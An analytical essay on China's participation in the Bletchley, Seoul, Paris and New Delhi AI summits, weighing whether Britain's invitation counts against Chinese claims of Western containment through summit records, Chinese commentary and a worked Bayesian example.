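# China at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits: evidence against containment?

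## The summits and the charge of containment

The AI safety summits are international meetings on the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The UK held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Heads of government, ministers, AI companies and researchers attend. At each summit, governments also issue joint statements that have no legal force, and each government decides whether to sign.

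China came to the first summit because Britain invited it. When James Cleverly, then the British foreign secretary, announced the invitation in September 2023, he pointed out that China was one of the leading nations in AI, as James and Young reported for Reuters. The invitation is puzzling because Britain is a close ally of the United States, and many Chinese officials, state media and scholars say that Western talk of AI safety serves to contain China. "Containment" was the American policy of holding back the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Applied to AI, it means slowing China's technology or limiting China's say over the rules.

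The British government invited China to Bletchley despite opposition from within the governing party. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) records that Liz Truss, a former prime minister from that party, wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, urging him to reconsider. The invitation looks like evidence against the charge of containment, but how strong it is depends on what exactly the charge is and which sessions the Chinese delegation could attend. Even after the official invitation, *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, described the extent of Beijing's participation as unclear.

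### Four summits

The Bletchley summit focused on "frontier AI". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, defines this as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones, so the category changes as the technology advances. The declaration warns that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and accepts that countries might approach the risks differently. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the text on 1 November 2023.

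The UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes the second day as a meeting between the prime minister and "a small group of governments, companies and experts". The resulting statement on testing new AI models, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries and the EU, but not China. However, Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that, according to the Chinese science ministry, its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, attended a ministerial meeting that day, although Britain had not listed him and he was missing from the group photograph.

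South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing by the Washington think tank CSIS, China could attend only the ministers' meeting on the second day. The leaders had met online the day before. China signed none of the summit's texts, which Australia's Department of Industry reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annex on safety research. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which they promised to identify thresholds beyond which the risks of frontier AI would be severe. Like China, Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but were missing from the ministers' list.

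France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 shifted the main focus to investment and adoption. It drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with about 30 countries at Bletchley. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the Paris Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed it, but the United States and the UK did not.

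The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The official text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), posted by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 89 endorsers, including China, the United States and the UK. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on an Indian public information site, gives a total of 91. Signing required little, since the endorsers mostly "take note of" voluntary platforms and guidelines and did not commit to model testing or risk thresholds. China's signature also does not prove that it had a strong presence at the summit. The summit week included the Chinese New Year, and one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) thought there was hardly any Chinese participation.

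| Date | Host | Who represented China | Sessions open to China | Main text, and whether China signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | UK (Bletchley Park) | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Day one; on day two a ministerial meeting, by the Chinese ministry's account | Bletchley Declaration: yes |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK (Seoul and online) | The summit texts name no Chinese delegate | Ministers' session on day two | Seoul Declaration (leaders): no. Seoul Ministerial Statement: no |
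| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris) | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | General summit of more than 100 countries | Paris Statement: yes |
| 16–20 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | The declaration names no Chinese delegate | General summit of more than 100 countries | New Delhi Declaration: yes |

China has signed the main text at three of the four summits. The United States has also signed at three, but only the Bletchley and New Delhi texts have both countries' signatures. China's invitation to Bletchley is much stronger evidence of the host's attitude to China than its invitations to Paris and New Delhi. About 30 countries attended Bletchley, so the host had to choose whom to invite. Paris and New Delhi each had more than 100, and leaving China out would have been remarkable.

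### Three versions of the charge

People who speak of containment through AI safety can mean at least three different things, and an invitation bears differently on each.

The simplest version of the charge is that Western governments exclude China from the talks. If that is right, one would expect them not to invite China to the summits, or to invite it but leave it out of the sessions where governments make decisions.

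In the rule-writing version of the charge, Western governments admit China to a process whose concepts, agenda and terms they have set. One would then expect them to invite China, because rules carry more authority over China once it has signed them.

In the technology-denial version of the charge, containment happens outside the summits, mainly through American controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. This version is consistent with China being invited or excluded, since a government can invite a Chinese vice minister to a conference and support a ban on chip sales in the same week.

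So the Bletchley invitation by itself is some evidence against the first version, is roughly what one would expect under the second, and has little bearing on the third. Someone who holds any of the three can also call the invitation a tactical exception to a general policy of containment.

If not inviting China proves exclusion and inviting it proves rule-writing, nothing the host does could count against the charge. To be worth testing, the rule-writing version must include a more specific claim, for example that the hosts ignore China's own proposals. A small piece of evidence already counts against that claim. In its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK government listed China's new statement of AI principles among the international efforts that participants had mentioned. But the same sentence listed South Korean, African and other initiatives,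 and listing them created no commitments.

The rule-writing version also predates the summit. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023) set it out in *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* ("Constructing international rules for the development of AI"), a report that the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published in October 2023, the month before Bletchley. They described the United States, Britain and the Netherlands as trying to monopolise the making of AI rules. Britain said the summit was meant to produce a common approach to AI risk, but they thought its real aim was to consolidate joint British and American leadership in future technologies. They did not mention that Britain had invited China.

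Lu and colleagues' treatment of an earlier conference suggests that the invitation might not have changed their minds. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted a summit in The Hague on military uses of AI, to which over 80 countries were invited. A Chinese representative spoke there, and China joined the closing statement. Lu and colleagues report all of this but still find that Western geopolitics limited the event's inclusiveness, because Russia was not invited.

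### The vocabulary of the dispute

Four terms recur on one side or the other.

"Small circle" (小圈子) is a Chinese political term for a closed group of American allies that makes decisions without others. Lu and colleagues apply it to the partners whose approval the United States seeks on questions of values, and warn that some countries want to turn such a circle's consensus into global rules.

"Discourse power" (话语权) is the ability to set the concepts and agenda that everyone else must use in debate. The same authors accuse Britain of seeking it through a plan to base an international AI regulator in London. But their institute also lists strengthening China's own international discourse power as one of its tasks, in its description of itself at the back of the report.

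The British government used the phrase "like-minded countries" for the states it admitted to certain summit sessions. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, told Bloomberg TV during the Bletchley summit that some sessions were for like-minded countries working together, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join", Reuters reported. In practice, these countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the UK, together with the EU. Of the nine countries besides the United States, all but Singapore are its formal allies. The same ten countries and the EU agreed to the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. British ministers and Chinese critics were to some extent describing the same thing. Lu and colleagues accuse Britain and the Netherlands of building an "alliance of shared ideas" (观念一致同盟), a phrase close in meaning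 to "like-minded".

The Global AI Governance Initiative is China's statement of principles for governing AI. China launched it on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering for the countries in its overseas infrastructure programme, as Yuan noted in the trade publication JW Insights. The Chinese delegation promoted it at Bletchley two weeks later. In the Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), posted by the Shanghai Development and Reform Commission, the government asks countries to give equal weight to development and security, and to respect other states' sovereignty when they supply AI abroad. It also opposes exclusive blocs and the deliberate obstruction of other countries' AI development. Those two objections closely match the exclusion and technology-denial versions of the charge, although the text names no country.

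An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched the first at Bletchley. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese institutions that its members present abroad as China's counterpart to these institutes. CSIS noted its appearance around the time of the Paris summit, and added that it does not work quite like the British and American institutes.

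### Who speaks for China

The available Chinese texts come from quite different kinds of author writing for different readers, so quoting any one of them as what "China says" can be misleading.

Ministry statements are the most authoritative sources but often the least informative. When Reuters asked why Wu had not appeared in public on the second day at Bletchley, his ministry referred the question to the British organisers. It also declined to say why China had not joined the agreement on testing. Such silence could reflect resentment, indifference or a wish to protect a working relationship, so it would be a mistake to infer any one of these from it.

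China's English-language state media write for foreigners. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), from the official news agency Xinhua, and *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023), from the state-owned China Daily, both reported Wu's speech in a cooperative tone. Xinhua led with his delegation's calls for exchange between countries and a larger role for developing ones. These reports are good evidence of how Beijing wanted to appear abroad, but much weaker evidence of what officials thought about British motives. Yuan's article on the delegation relays Xinhua's, so the two should count as one source.

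Chinese-language state media, such as the People's Daily and the Chinese edition of the Global Times, address readers at home. Their commentary can be much sharper than the English coverage of the same event, but a signed opinion column in one of these papers is not a government statement.

Think tanks vary in how close they are to the state. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies belongs to the city government and says its purpose is to serve party and government decisions, so its reports are best read as advice. That advice can evidently combine suspicion of a process with willingness to join it. Lu and colleagues accuse Britain of seeking control over the rules, but in the same document they recommend that China set up dialogues on AI security and stability with the United States and Britain, to find common ground and prevent misjudgement.

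Tone also varies between institutions. In November 2024 the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing previewed the first meeting of an American-led network of AI safety institutes. China was not in the network, which made the meeting an obvious occasion for talk of small circles. Yet CISS's *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024) opens neutrally, even warmly, with the expectation that the meeting would set a new direction for global AI governance. Lu Chuanying, the first-named author of the Shanghai report, is also an invited expert at CISS, so the two institutions are not rival camps.

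Academic articles take the longest to appear and usually give the fullest reasoning. Scholars write under their own names and disagree with one another, but they also work under censorship, so some Chinese scholars may defend British motives privately even if none has done so in print.

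## The case that the invitations count against containment

A government determined to exclude China from AI governance would not invite it to the first AI safety summit. Britain did invite it, and doing so hurt Rishi Sunak's government politically at home. The invitation is therefore evidence that Britain did not have that aim.

Sunak and his ministers were mostly answering British critics who thought the invitation too generous, and the think tanks that defended it were arguing about how to reduce the dangers of AI. Few of these defenders were replying to Chinese suspicions, but their reasons still matter here because they suggest what a government with no wish to contain China might have wanted from its presence.

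### The reasons British ministers gave

James Cleverly, who announced the invitation as foreign secretary, said the government could not protect people in Britain from AI's dangers while leaving out a country at the forefront of the technology, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. In a written answer to the UK Parliament, the government repeated this argument and added that it had judged the invitation to be in the national interest.

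A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) answered the critics in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, and that inviting China might not have been easy but was right. After China signed the Bletchley Declaration, Sunak (2023) recalled in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that some people had said Britain should not invite China and others that it would never get an agreement with China, and he said "both were wrong".

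None of this expresses much goodwill towards China, which arguably makes it more believable. Sunak had warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that in the most extreme case people could lose control of it completely. A model built in China could do that damage in Britain. If he believed this, he had a selfish reason to want China at the summit. But a minister who invited China for some other reason would probably have said the same thing in public.

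Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, made a similar case in an interview with City A.M., a London business newspaper (*UK minister*). He said it would be unsafe for the world to have "a Chinese method" of ensuring safety and another method for everybody else. This is an argument for including China, but it is also close to what critics of Western rule-writing fear, since somebody has to choose the single method, and Britain was hosting the meeting and drafting its agenda.

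According to Chatham House, Britain also had a self-interested motive. It wanted to become a leader in AI regulation and a technology "superpower", and recognised that it would have to involve China to some extent. Several G7 leaders were also planning to miss the summit, so Chinese attendance would help Britain assert its role. Chatham House supported the invitation, but this motive makes it weaker evidence against containment, because a host that wants an important summit has a reason to invite China even if it would rather China had no influence.

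However, Chatham House also described how far the invitation departed from recent British policy. Britain had barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network, called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", and joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for a large attack on Microsoft's email software in 2021. Its allies also expected it to stay close to the US position. This makes the invitation stronger evidence than it would be if Britain routinely invited China to such events.

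### The case from outside government

The most developed argument for inviting China came from a workshop that GovAI, a British research organisation, held before the summit without government involvement. Garfinkel and Heim reported the discussions in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, but said they were not presenting a consensus.

Several attendees thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks. The G7, the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and meetings initiated by the United States would leave China out by default. The UN would include it, but might struggle to get anything done. Waiting for a later summit was also risky, because China was still working out its AI policy and would be more likely to adopt a global framework if it saw itself as a co-creator. Garfinkel and Heim added that export controls on chips would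 probably only delay China's ability to build dangerous models, so other countries would eventually need its cooperation.

If Western-led forums leave China out by default, British officials had to choose to include it, which makes the invitation stronger evidence against containment. But the same premise also gives the critics considerable support, because it means that China was already left out of most discussions of AI among rich countries. The point about co-creation is also ambiguous, because a host could want China to help write the framework or only to feel that it had helped.

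One attendee opposed inviting China, arguing that it could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim listed the possible drawbacks: other participants might lose enthusiasm, disagreement might increase, and people might speak less freely about some subjects with Chinese officials in the room. They thought smaller side meetings would partly solve these problems. Britain's closed sessions for "like-minded countries" resemble that solution, and a host with no wish to contain China might also have held them, so they do not by themselves show that the invitation was insincere.

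Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the summit's progress "a major diplomatic achievement" in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023). He wrote that Britain had "enticed" China to sign a joint commitment on testing models before release, but the British government did not list China among the parties to that agreement. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration. Carnegie staff had helped the British government with parts of the summit, so Cuéllar was not a detached observer. He attended the final closed session, where how best to engage China was still an open question.

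A year later, his colleague Singer (2024) called the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct" in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*. He thought it had let Britain act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. He also reported that China's leaders now repeatedly praised Bletchley, though he quoted none of that praise. He wanted Britain to examine technical exchanges on AI safety carefully, in case they improved China's AI capabilities. He evidently saw no contradiction in welcoming China to the talks while withholding technology from it.

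### Chinese voices in favour

Some Chinese experts were at least as enthusiastic. Li Zonghui, a specialist in AI law at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, said in Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) that when people later looked for the origin of AI governance, the declaration would be "the first thing they will come up with". He thought China's involvement was beneficial because China could speak for the Global South and offer an approach different from the West's. China lets companies commercialise AI first and regulates when it needs to, he said, whereas the EU regulates in advance. His account is hard to reconcile with the idea that China merely signed other people's rules, although the same article carried a harsh comment about a "small circle".

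Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing and a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, called the declaration "an important step" in the Global Times interview *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023). She thought China's large AI market, its research and its record of international cooperation were important reasons for Britain's invitation. She also saw principles from China's own Global AI Governance Initiative reflected in the declaration, including human-centred AI and non-discrimination. Chinese influence on the text would count against the rule-writing version, but the overlap does not show that Britain took anything from Beijing, because both ideas were common in Western documents well before October 2023. Zhang preferred to build lasting institutions through the UN, and in the same interview she criticised American chip controls.

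The Chinese attendees at Bletchley also included people from outside the official delegation. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, lists people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent, as well as Concordia's chief executive. A host that wanted Chinese attendance only for show could have invited just one vice minister. Concordia interpreted the turnout and China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration as a sign that China was interested in engaging with other countries on AI.

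State media also repeated Western versions of the argument. In *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety*, an English-language article in China's Science and Technology Daily, Tang (2023) quoted Elon Musk's remark that without Chinese participants "it's pointless", and Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, on the need to include China in dealing with global catastrophic risks. These quotations are evidence that Beijing liked foreigners to hear that China was indispensable, but they don't show whether Chinese officials trusted the British. Li and Zhang likewise welcomed the summit's outcome without vouching for its host's motives.

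Others hoped AI would improve relations between China and the United States. Sim reported in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, that the declaration was the first international agreement both countries had signed since 2018. One foreign policy expert told the newspaper that AI and climate change could become "new ballast stones" that would steady the relationship. Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre called cooperation on AI regulation "low-hanging fruit" for the two presidents.

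Later events partly support them. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) lists several joint steps, including a round of government talks and an agreement to limit AI in the control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the US and Chinese presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). These steps came after Bletchley, but that does not show that Bletchley caused any of them.

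Even a lot of cooperation would not rule out containment. Robert Trager, an expert on AI governance at Oxford, compared cooperation on AI with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in an interview for *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023). The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to that treaty without having good relations. Trager meant this as encouragement, but the United States was containing the Soviet Union at the time, so his example also shows that a government can sign agreements with a rival while containing it.

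### Was the invitation a costly signal?

Governments have reasons to lie about what they want, so a statement that any government could make is weak evidence of its intentions. An action is better evidence if a government with different intentions would have had too much to lose by taking it. Scholars of international relations call such an action a costly signal.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by paying up front, for example to mobilise troops, and cannot get that money back whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that voters and rivals at home will punish them for breaking, in which case they lose nothing as long as they keep their word. Fearon was mainly interested in how states show that they will carry out threats and commitments. Britain would have needed to show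 that it was not hostile, but the test is similar and depends on whether a hostile government would have done the same.

The invitation looks more like a sunk cost. Liz Truss and others in Sunak's party criticised it before the summit, and he could not undo that. The timing was also awkward because, as The Independent pointed out, security rows, including the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, had already strained relations with China. Still, the political damage was modest. Enduring an angry letter from Truss, his predecessor, who had spent seven weeks in office, is a far smaller burden than mobilising an army.

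The invitation does not fit the idea of tied hands very well. Sunak had defended it in public, so withdrawing it would have embarrassed him, but his loudest critics at home wanted him to do so and would have rewarded him for it. He had also promised China very little. After inviting China to a two-day meeting, Britain could still exclude it from some sessions and from later institutions, and refuse to trade in chips, without breaking its word.

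*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) reports experiments on how different types and sizes of cost affect a signal's credibility. Sunk costs and tied hands made signals more credible when the costs were high, but low costs did no better than none. The same was true of "installment costs", which a government commits itself to paying in future. A British promise to support China's place at every later summit, whatever the objections at home, would have come closer to this type. Only "reducible" costs, which the sender pays now and can recover by keeping its word, helped even when small. Sunak recovered some of his costs when China signed, but that depended on China's decision and not on Britain keeping a promise.

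Quek's results suggest that the invitation should have persuaded few people who doubted Britain's intentions, though he studied whether observers believe that a state is resolved, which is not quite the same as whether they believe it is friendly. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament and found that both of Fearon's signals worked, but that politicians differed in how credible they found them, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy. If Chinese officials are similar, two of them could have drawn quite different conclusions from the same invitation.

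Truss would have criticised Sunak just as fiercely if he had secretly meant to steer China into accepting British rules. A government that wanted to keep China out would gain little by putting up with that criticism, but one that wanted China's signature on a text it had drafted would gain a lot, and might consider a week of bad press worth it.

### How far the invitation should change someone's mind

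Some simple arithmetic makes this difference clearer. All the numbers that follow are illustrative guesses, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that Britain did or did not want to exclude China. They think a government that wanted to exclude China would invite it anyway with probability 0.1, perhaps for prestige, and a government that didn't would invite it with probability 0.6. The second number is well below 1 because even a government that didn't want to exclude China might leave it out under pressure from domestic critics, or out of worry that China would make the summit less productive.

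In a hypothetical group of 200 governments, half want to exclude China. Ten of those 100 invite it, as do 60 of the other 100. Of the 70 governments that invite China, then, one in seven wants to exclude it. After learning of the invitation, the person should lower the probability that Britain wanted to exclude China from 50% to about 14%.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. In terms of odds, it is:

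odds after the invitation = odds before × (probability of inviting if the charge is true ÷ probability of inviting if it is false)

For exclusion, the fraction in brackets is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or one sixth. Starting from even odds, this gives odds of one to six, which is again about 14%. The same rule can be applied to each version of the charge:

| Version of the charge | Chance of an invitation if the charge is true | Chance if it is false | Belief before | Belief after |
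|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 0.10 | 0.60 | 50% | 14% |
| Rule-writing | 0.50 | 0.60 | 50% | 45% |
| Technology denial | 0.58 | 0.60 | 50% | 49% |

The invitation hardly counts against the rule-writing version, and it barely changes belief in the technology-denial version, because the two probabilities there are nearly equal. Each row compares one version being true with that same version being false. The beliefs don't have to add up to 100%, since Britain could have been doing more than one of these things, or none.

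The result for exclusion depends on what "exclusion" means. The figure of 0.1 fits a government that wanted to keep China out of the summit entirely. A government content to keep China out of the most important sessions would be much more likely to invite it. If the chance of an invitation in that case was 0.4, belief in exclusion would fall only to 40%.

The conclusion also depends on how confident someone was beforehand. Using the original numbers, someone who was 90% sure that Britain wanted to exclude China would still be 60% sure after the invitation. A suspicious official in Beijing could therefore give the invitation its proper weight and still believe the charge. The official's opinion might look unchanged to others despite the large drop in confidence.

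The later invitations were less informative than the first. A second invitation as informative as the first would lower belief in exclusion from 14% to about 3%, so the Seoul invitation should lower it by less. Britain co-hosted Seoul, and dropping China six months after Bletchley would have been a conspicuous snub, so even a reluctant host might have kept it on the list. The invitations to the much larger summits in Paris and New Delhi hardly count as evidence.

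The invitation is good evidence against the claim that Britain wanted to keep China out altogether. But readers who shared Lu and colleagues' complaint about rule-writing had little reason to change their minds when a Chinese vice minister appeared on stage at Bletchley Park.

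## Chinese readings that kept the containment view in 2023

Chinese diplomats were already accusing the United States of building closed AI clubs before Britain announced that it had invited China to Bletchley. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was seeking technological hegemony and trying to build exclusive groups (Zhang 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). Chinese commentators who wrote about Bletchley that autumn therefore had an existing view of Western motives to draw on, and the invitation gave them a reason to reconsider it.

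Several Chinese commentaries kept the containment view in 2023 despite Britain's invitation to the Bletchley summit. Some argued that Britain had only half invited China, which they counted as exclusion. Others thought Britain had invited China because the summit would have looked absurd without it, not out of goodwill. Global Times suggested that Western governments were courting China in some areas while cracking down on it in others. Articles often combined two of these arguments, but disproving each would require different evidence.

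### Half an invitation

On 16 September 2023 the Guardian reported that Sunak was considering barring Chinese officials from the second day of the two-day summit. Two state-run English-language newspapers, China Daily and Global Times, responded the next day.

China Daily made the fuller argument in an editorial, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). The newspaper recalled that Britain had first suggested inviting only "like-minded" governments and now said that China would be present "in some capacity", which could mean on the sidelines. China Daily thought it ludicrous for a leading AI country to send a delegation to wait for other people's decisions, and concluded that the summit seemed intended to let a "US-led club" impose its own rules. The editorial combines the exclusion and rule-writing versions of the charge, since keeping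 China out of the important sessions lets the club write the rules.

China Daily twice blamed Washington's objections for the limits on China's role, without giving a source. As the summit opened, Global Times, also a state newspaper, mentioned in its editorial *Do not interpret China's participation in global AI safety summit narrowly* (2023) that President Biden's top science adviser had called the invitation a "terrific idea". That fits poorly with China Daily's claim, though one adviser's praise doesn't rule out objections elsewhere in the US government. Song (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai news site Kankanews, wrote that many of Britain's allies had opposed the invitation from the start, but did not name them. If the restrictions came mainly from worried members of Sunak's own party, there is much less reason to call the summit an American project.

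Six weeks before the summit, China Daily asked Britain to invite China as a "full participant" and said the summit would be a tool for Washington if Britain did not. An invitation to every session would therefore have counted against the charge. To its credit, the newspaper set this test before it could know what Britain would do.

By that standard the editorial was about half right. Britain did hold sessions for like-minded countries without China. But the Chinese delegation did more than wait for decisions, because Wu spoke at the opening plenary and China agreed to the declaration. China Daily had also expected the summit to become a regular event for drafting AI regulations, but governments at Bletchley agreed only to voluntary texts.

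The argument holds only if the closed sessions mattered more than the open ones. Zhao Chen, who studies international relations at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Kankanews before the summit that the first day was about the risks of AI and the second was about what to do about them. If he was right, a delegation admitted only to the first day would help describe the problem but have no say in the response.

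Global Times discussed the Guardian's report in *UK continued hyping of 'China spies' farce exposed Sunak admin's weakness* (2023). Cui Hongjian, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, told the newspaper that China could respond to such a "discriminative restriction" by refusing to take part, and that the summit would then lose its allure. Li Guanjie, a research fellow in Shanghai, thought some Chinese companies might also stay away because the spying allegations would make them fear for their safety.

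China attended anyway, as did Alibaba and Tencent. Cui had only said what China could do, so this was not a failed prediction. If Chinese officials had thought that attending would mostly lend their name to other people's rules, they could have stayed at home, and Cui had given them a respectable reason in print. They presumably expected to gain more than they lost. They may still have believed the charge, since a government might well want a seat at a meeting whose host it distrusts. The restriction may also have been milder than the one Cui objected to, as the Chinese ministry told Reuters that its delegation had joined a ministerial meeting on the second day.

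### An invitation Britain could not avoid

Shen Yi, who studies the governance of cyberspace at Fudan University in Shanghai, was unimpressed for a different reason. In Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), published the day before the summit, he said that the event would suffer a huge blow, and perhaps lose all its significance, if China did not attend. He told Song more bluntly, in Chinese, that leaving China out would be "laughable" (可笑的), and that because everyone knew this, Britain was never going to do it. Shen thought Sunak wanted the summit to raise Britain's standing after Brexit and distract from his problems at home.

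China Daily's unsigned comment *China's AI initiative serves common good* (2023), published four days after the summit, made the same case. It argued that nobody with even a basic knowledge of AI could "afford to keep China away" from a global summit on it, because Chinese institutions had filed 29,863 AI-related patent applications in the previous year, more than 40% of the world's total. Zhang Zhouxiang's China Daily column *AI summit not a tool to dictate high-tech rules* (2023) cited a ranking in which nine of the ten institutions with the most AI papers were in China. Global Times cited a count of large language models that put China's share at 40% and America's at 50%. All three figures show that China's AI sector was very large. But the summit was about the most capable models, and the figures don't show how China's best models compared with American ones.

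Cleverly and Sunak had also stressed China's importance in AI, but they cited it to prove they were serious about safety, whereas Shen took it to mean that they had no choice but to invite China. If he was right, we can't infer from the invitation what Britain wanted.

However, Britain probably had a choice. Truss wanted Sunak to withdraw the invitation, and Zhang Zhouxiang reported that Iain Duncan Smith, another Conservative MP, was attacking the government for having made it. China Daily had complained of Sunak's "flip-flopping" over whether to invite China, and Global Times said Britain had been a step away from leaving China out. If Britain came that close to excluding China, it was not forced to invite it. In the same week, the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI, and China had no place in those talks despite its huge AI sector. The comparison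 is imperfect because the G7 has a fixed membership and nobody expected it to invite China. Still, China's weight made an invitation to Bletchley more likely, but not inevitable.

Shen's argument is harder to test than China Daily's editorial. If Britain had left China out, he would have had to admit that China's weight was not enough to secure an invitation. But he had already said that a summit without China might be meaningless, so he could have taken either decision as a sign of China's importance. A researcher could check whether Chinese attendance made any difference, for example by comparing what agreements with and without China achieved.

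This argument also leaves more room for approval than the complaint about half an invitation. Zhang Zhouxiang wrote that Britain "cannot be faulted" for inviting China, and that the organisers, however Western their summit was, were not adopting an "ostrich policy". In its comment of 6 November, China Daily accused some "scatterbrained Western politicians" of having tried to turn the meeting into a biased discussion before it began. The word "tried" suggests that they had failed. This is very different from the newspaper's warning in September. However, the November comment did not mention the closed sessions, so the newspaper may have dropped that complaint without deciding that it was wrong.

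### The same charge before and after China signed

Qin An, a cyber security specialist at the China Society of Police Law, commented in Global Times on 31 October and 2 November. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, so comparing his two comments is the closest available test of whether the summit changed a critic's mind.

On 31 October, Qin responded to the Guardian's report about banning Chinese officials from half of the summit. Global Times quoted him as saying that the decision, "if true", once again reflected a Western tendency to provoke confrontation. He said AI governance needed the whole international community, but the so-called like-minded countries were following the American approach of excluding China and forming a "small circle" of core allies. On 2 November, Global Times quoted Qin making the same points in the same order and in nearly the same words, with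 the main change being the omission of "if true". The same article also carried Li Zonghui's warm welcome for the declaration.

Qin had good reason to drop the "if". He had been complaining about the closed sessions, and on 1 November Dowden confirmed on television that there would be some. China's signature did not address that complaint. A second day fully open to China would have counted against his view, so dropping the "if" is weak evidence that nothing would have moved him.

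Qin may also have made the charge only once. Global Times dated the second set of remarks to Thursday 2 November, but the wording is so close to the first that the newspaper may have reused his earlier remarks. Another reason for caution is that Song's article attributes almost the same passage to Shen Yi. In that version, Shen says that AI governance needs the whole international community, but the G7 countries are holding small meetings with their allies and so have not given up the old routine of forming a "small circle" (小圈子) of core allies. Both outlets also printed the prediction that the United States would find it hard to accept British leadership on AI, which Global Times attributed to Qin and Kankanews to Shen.

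The reporters may have worked from shared material, or one of them may have mixed up two experts. The phrases may also be so standard in Chinese commentary that two people used them independently. In any case, it would be unwise to count the three appearances of the "small circle" charge as three separate judgements.

Qin's other comments on 31 October suggest that the circle was less united than the phrase implies. He said that Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October to get a head start on the British summit, and that even America's "so-called allies" were in "white-hot competition" over who would govern AI. If Qin is right about this competition, it is hard to see Bletchley as the work of a group that simply follows Washington, though competing governments could still agree to keep China out.

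### Chinese-language articles

The few Chinese-language articles available from those weeks do not contain the bluntest accusations about Bletchley, even though state media often take a sharper tone at home.

Song's report for Kankanews is close to the English-language press. It quotes Shen on the small circle, and Zhao Chen says in it that Britain wanted to seize discourse power in AI rule-making. But Zhao was more careful than anyone Global Times quoted on the subject, and thought the charge should be judged by what the rules contained. He asked whether the like-minded countries would work out methods that everyone could use, or a code of conduct that suited their own interests and values, and said that this needed close observation.

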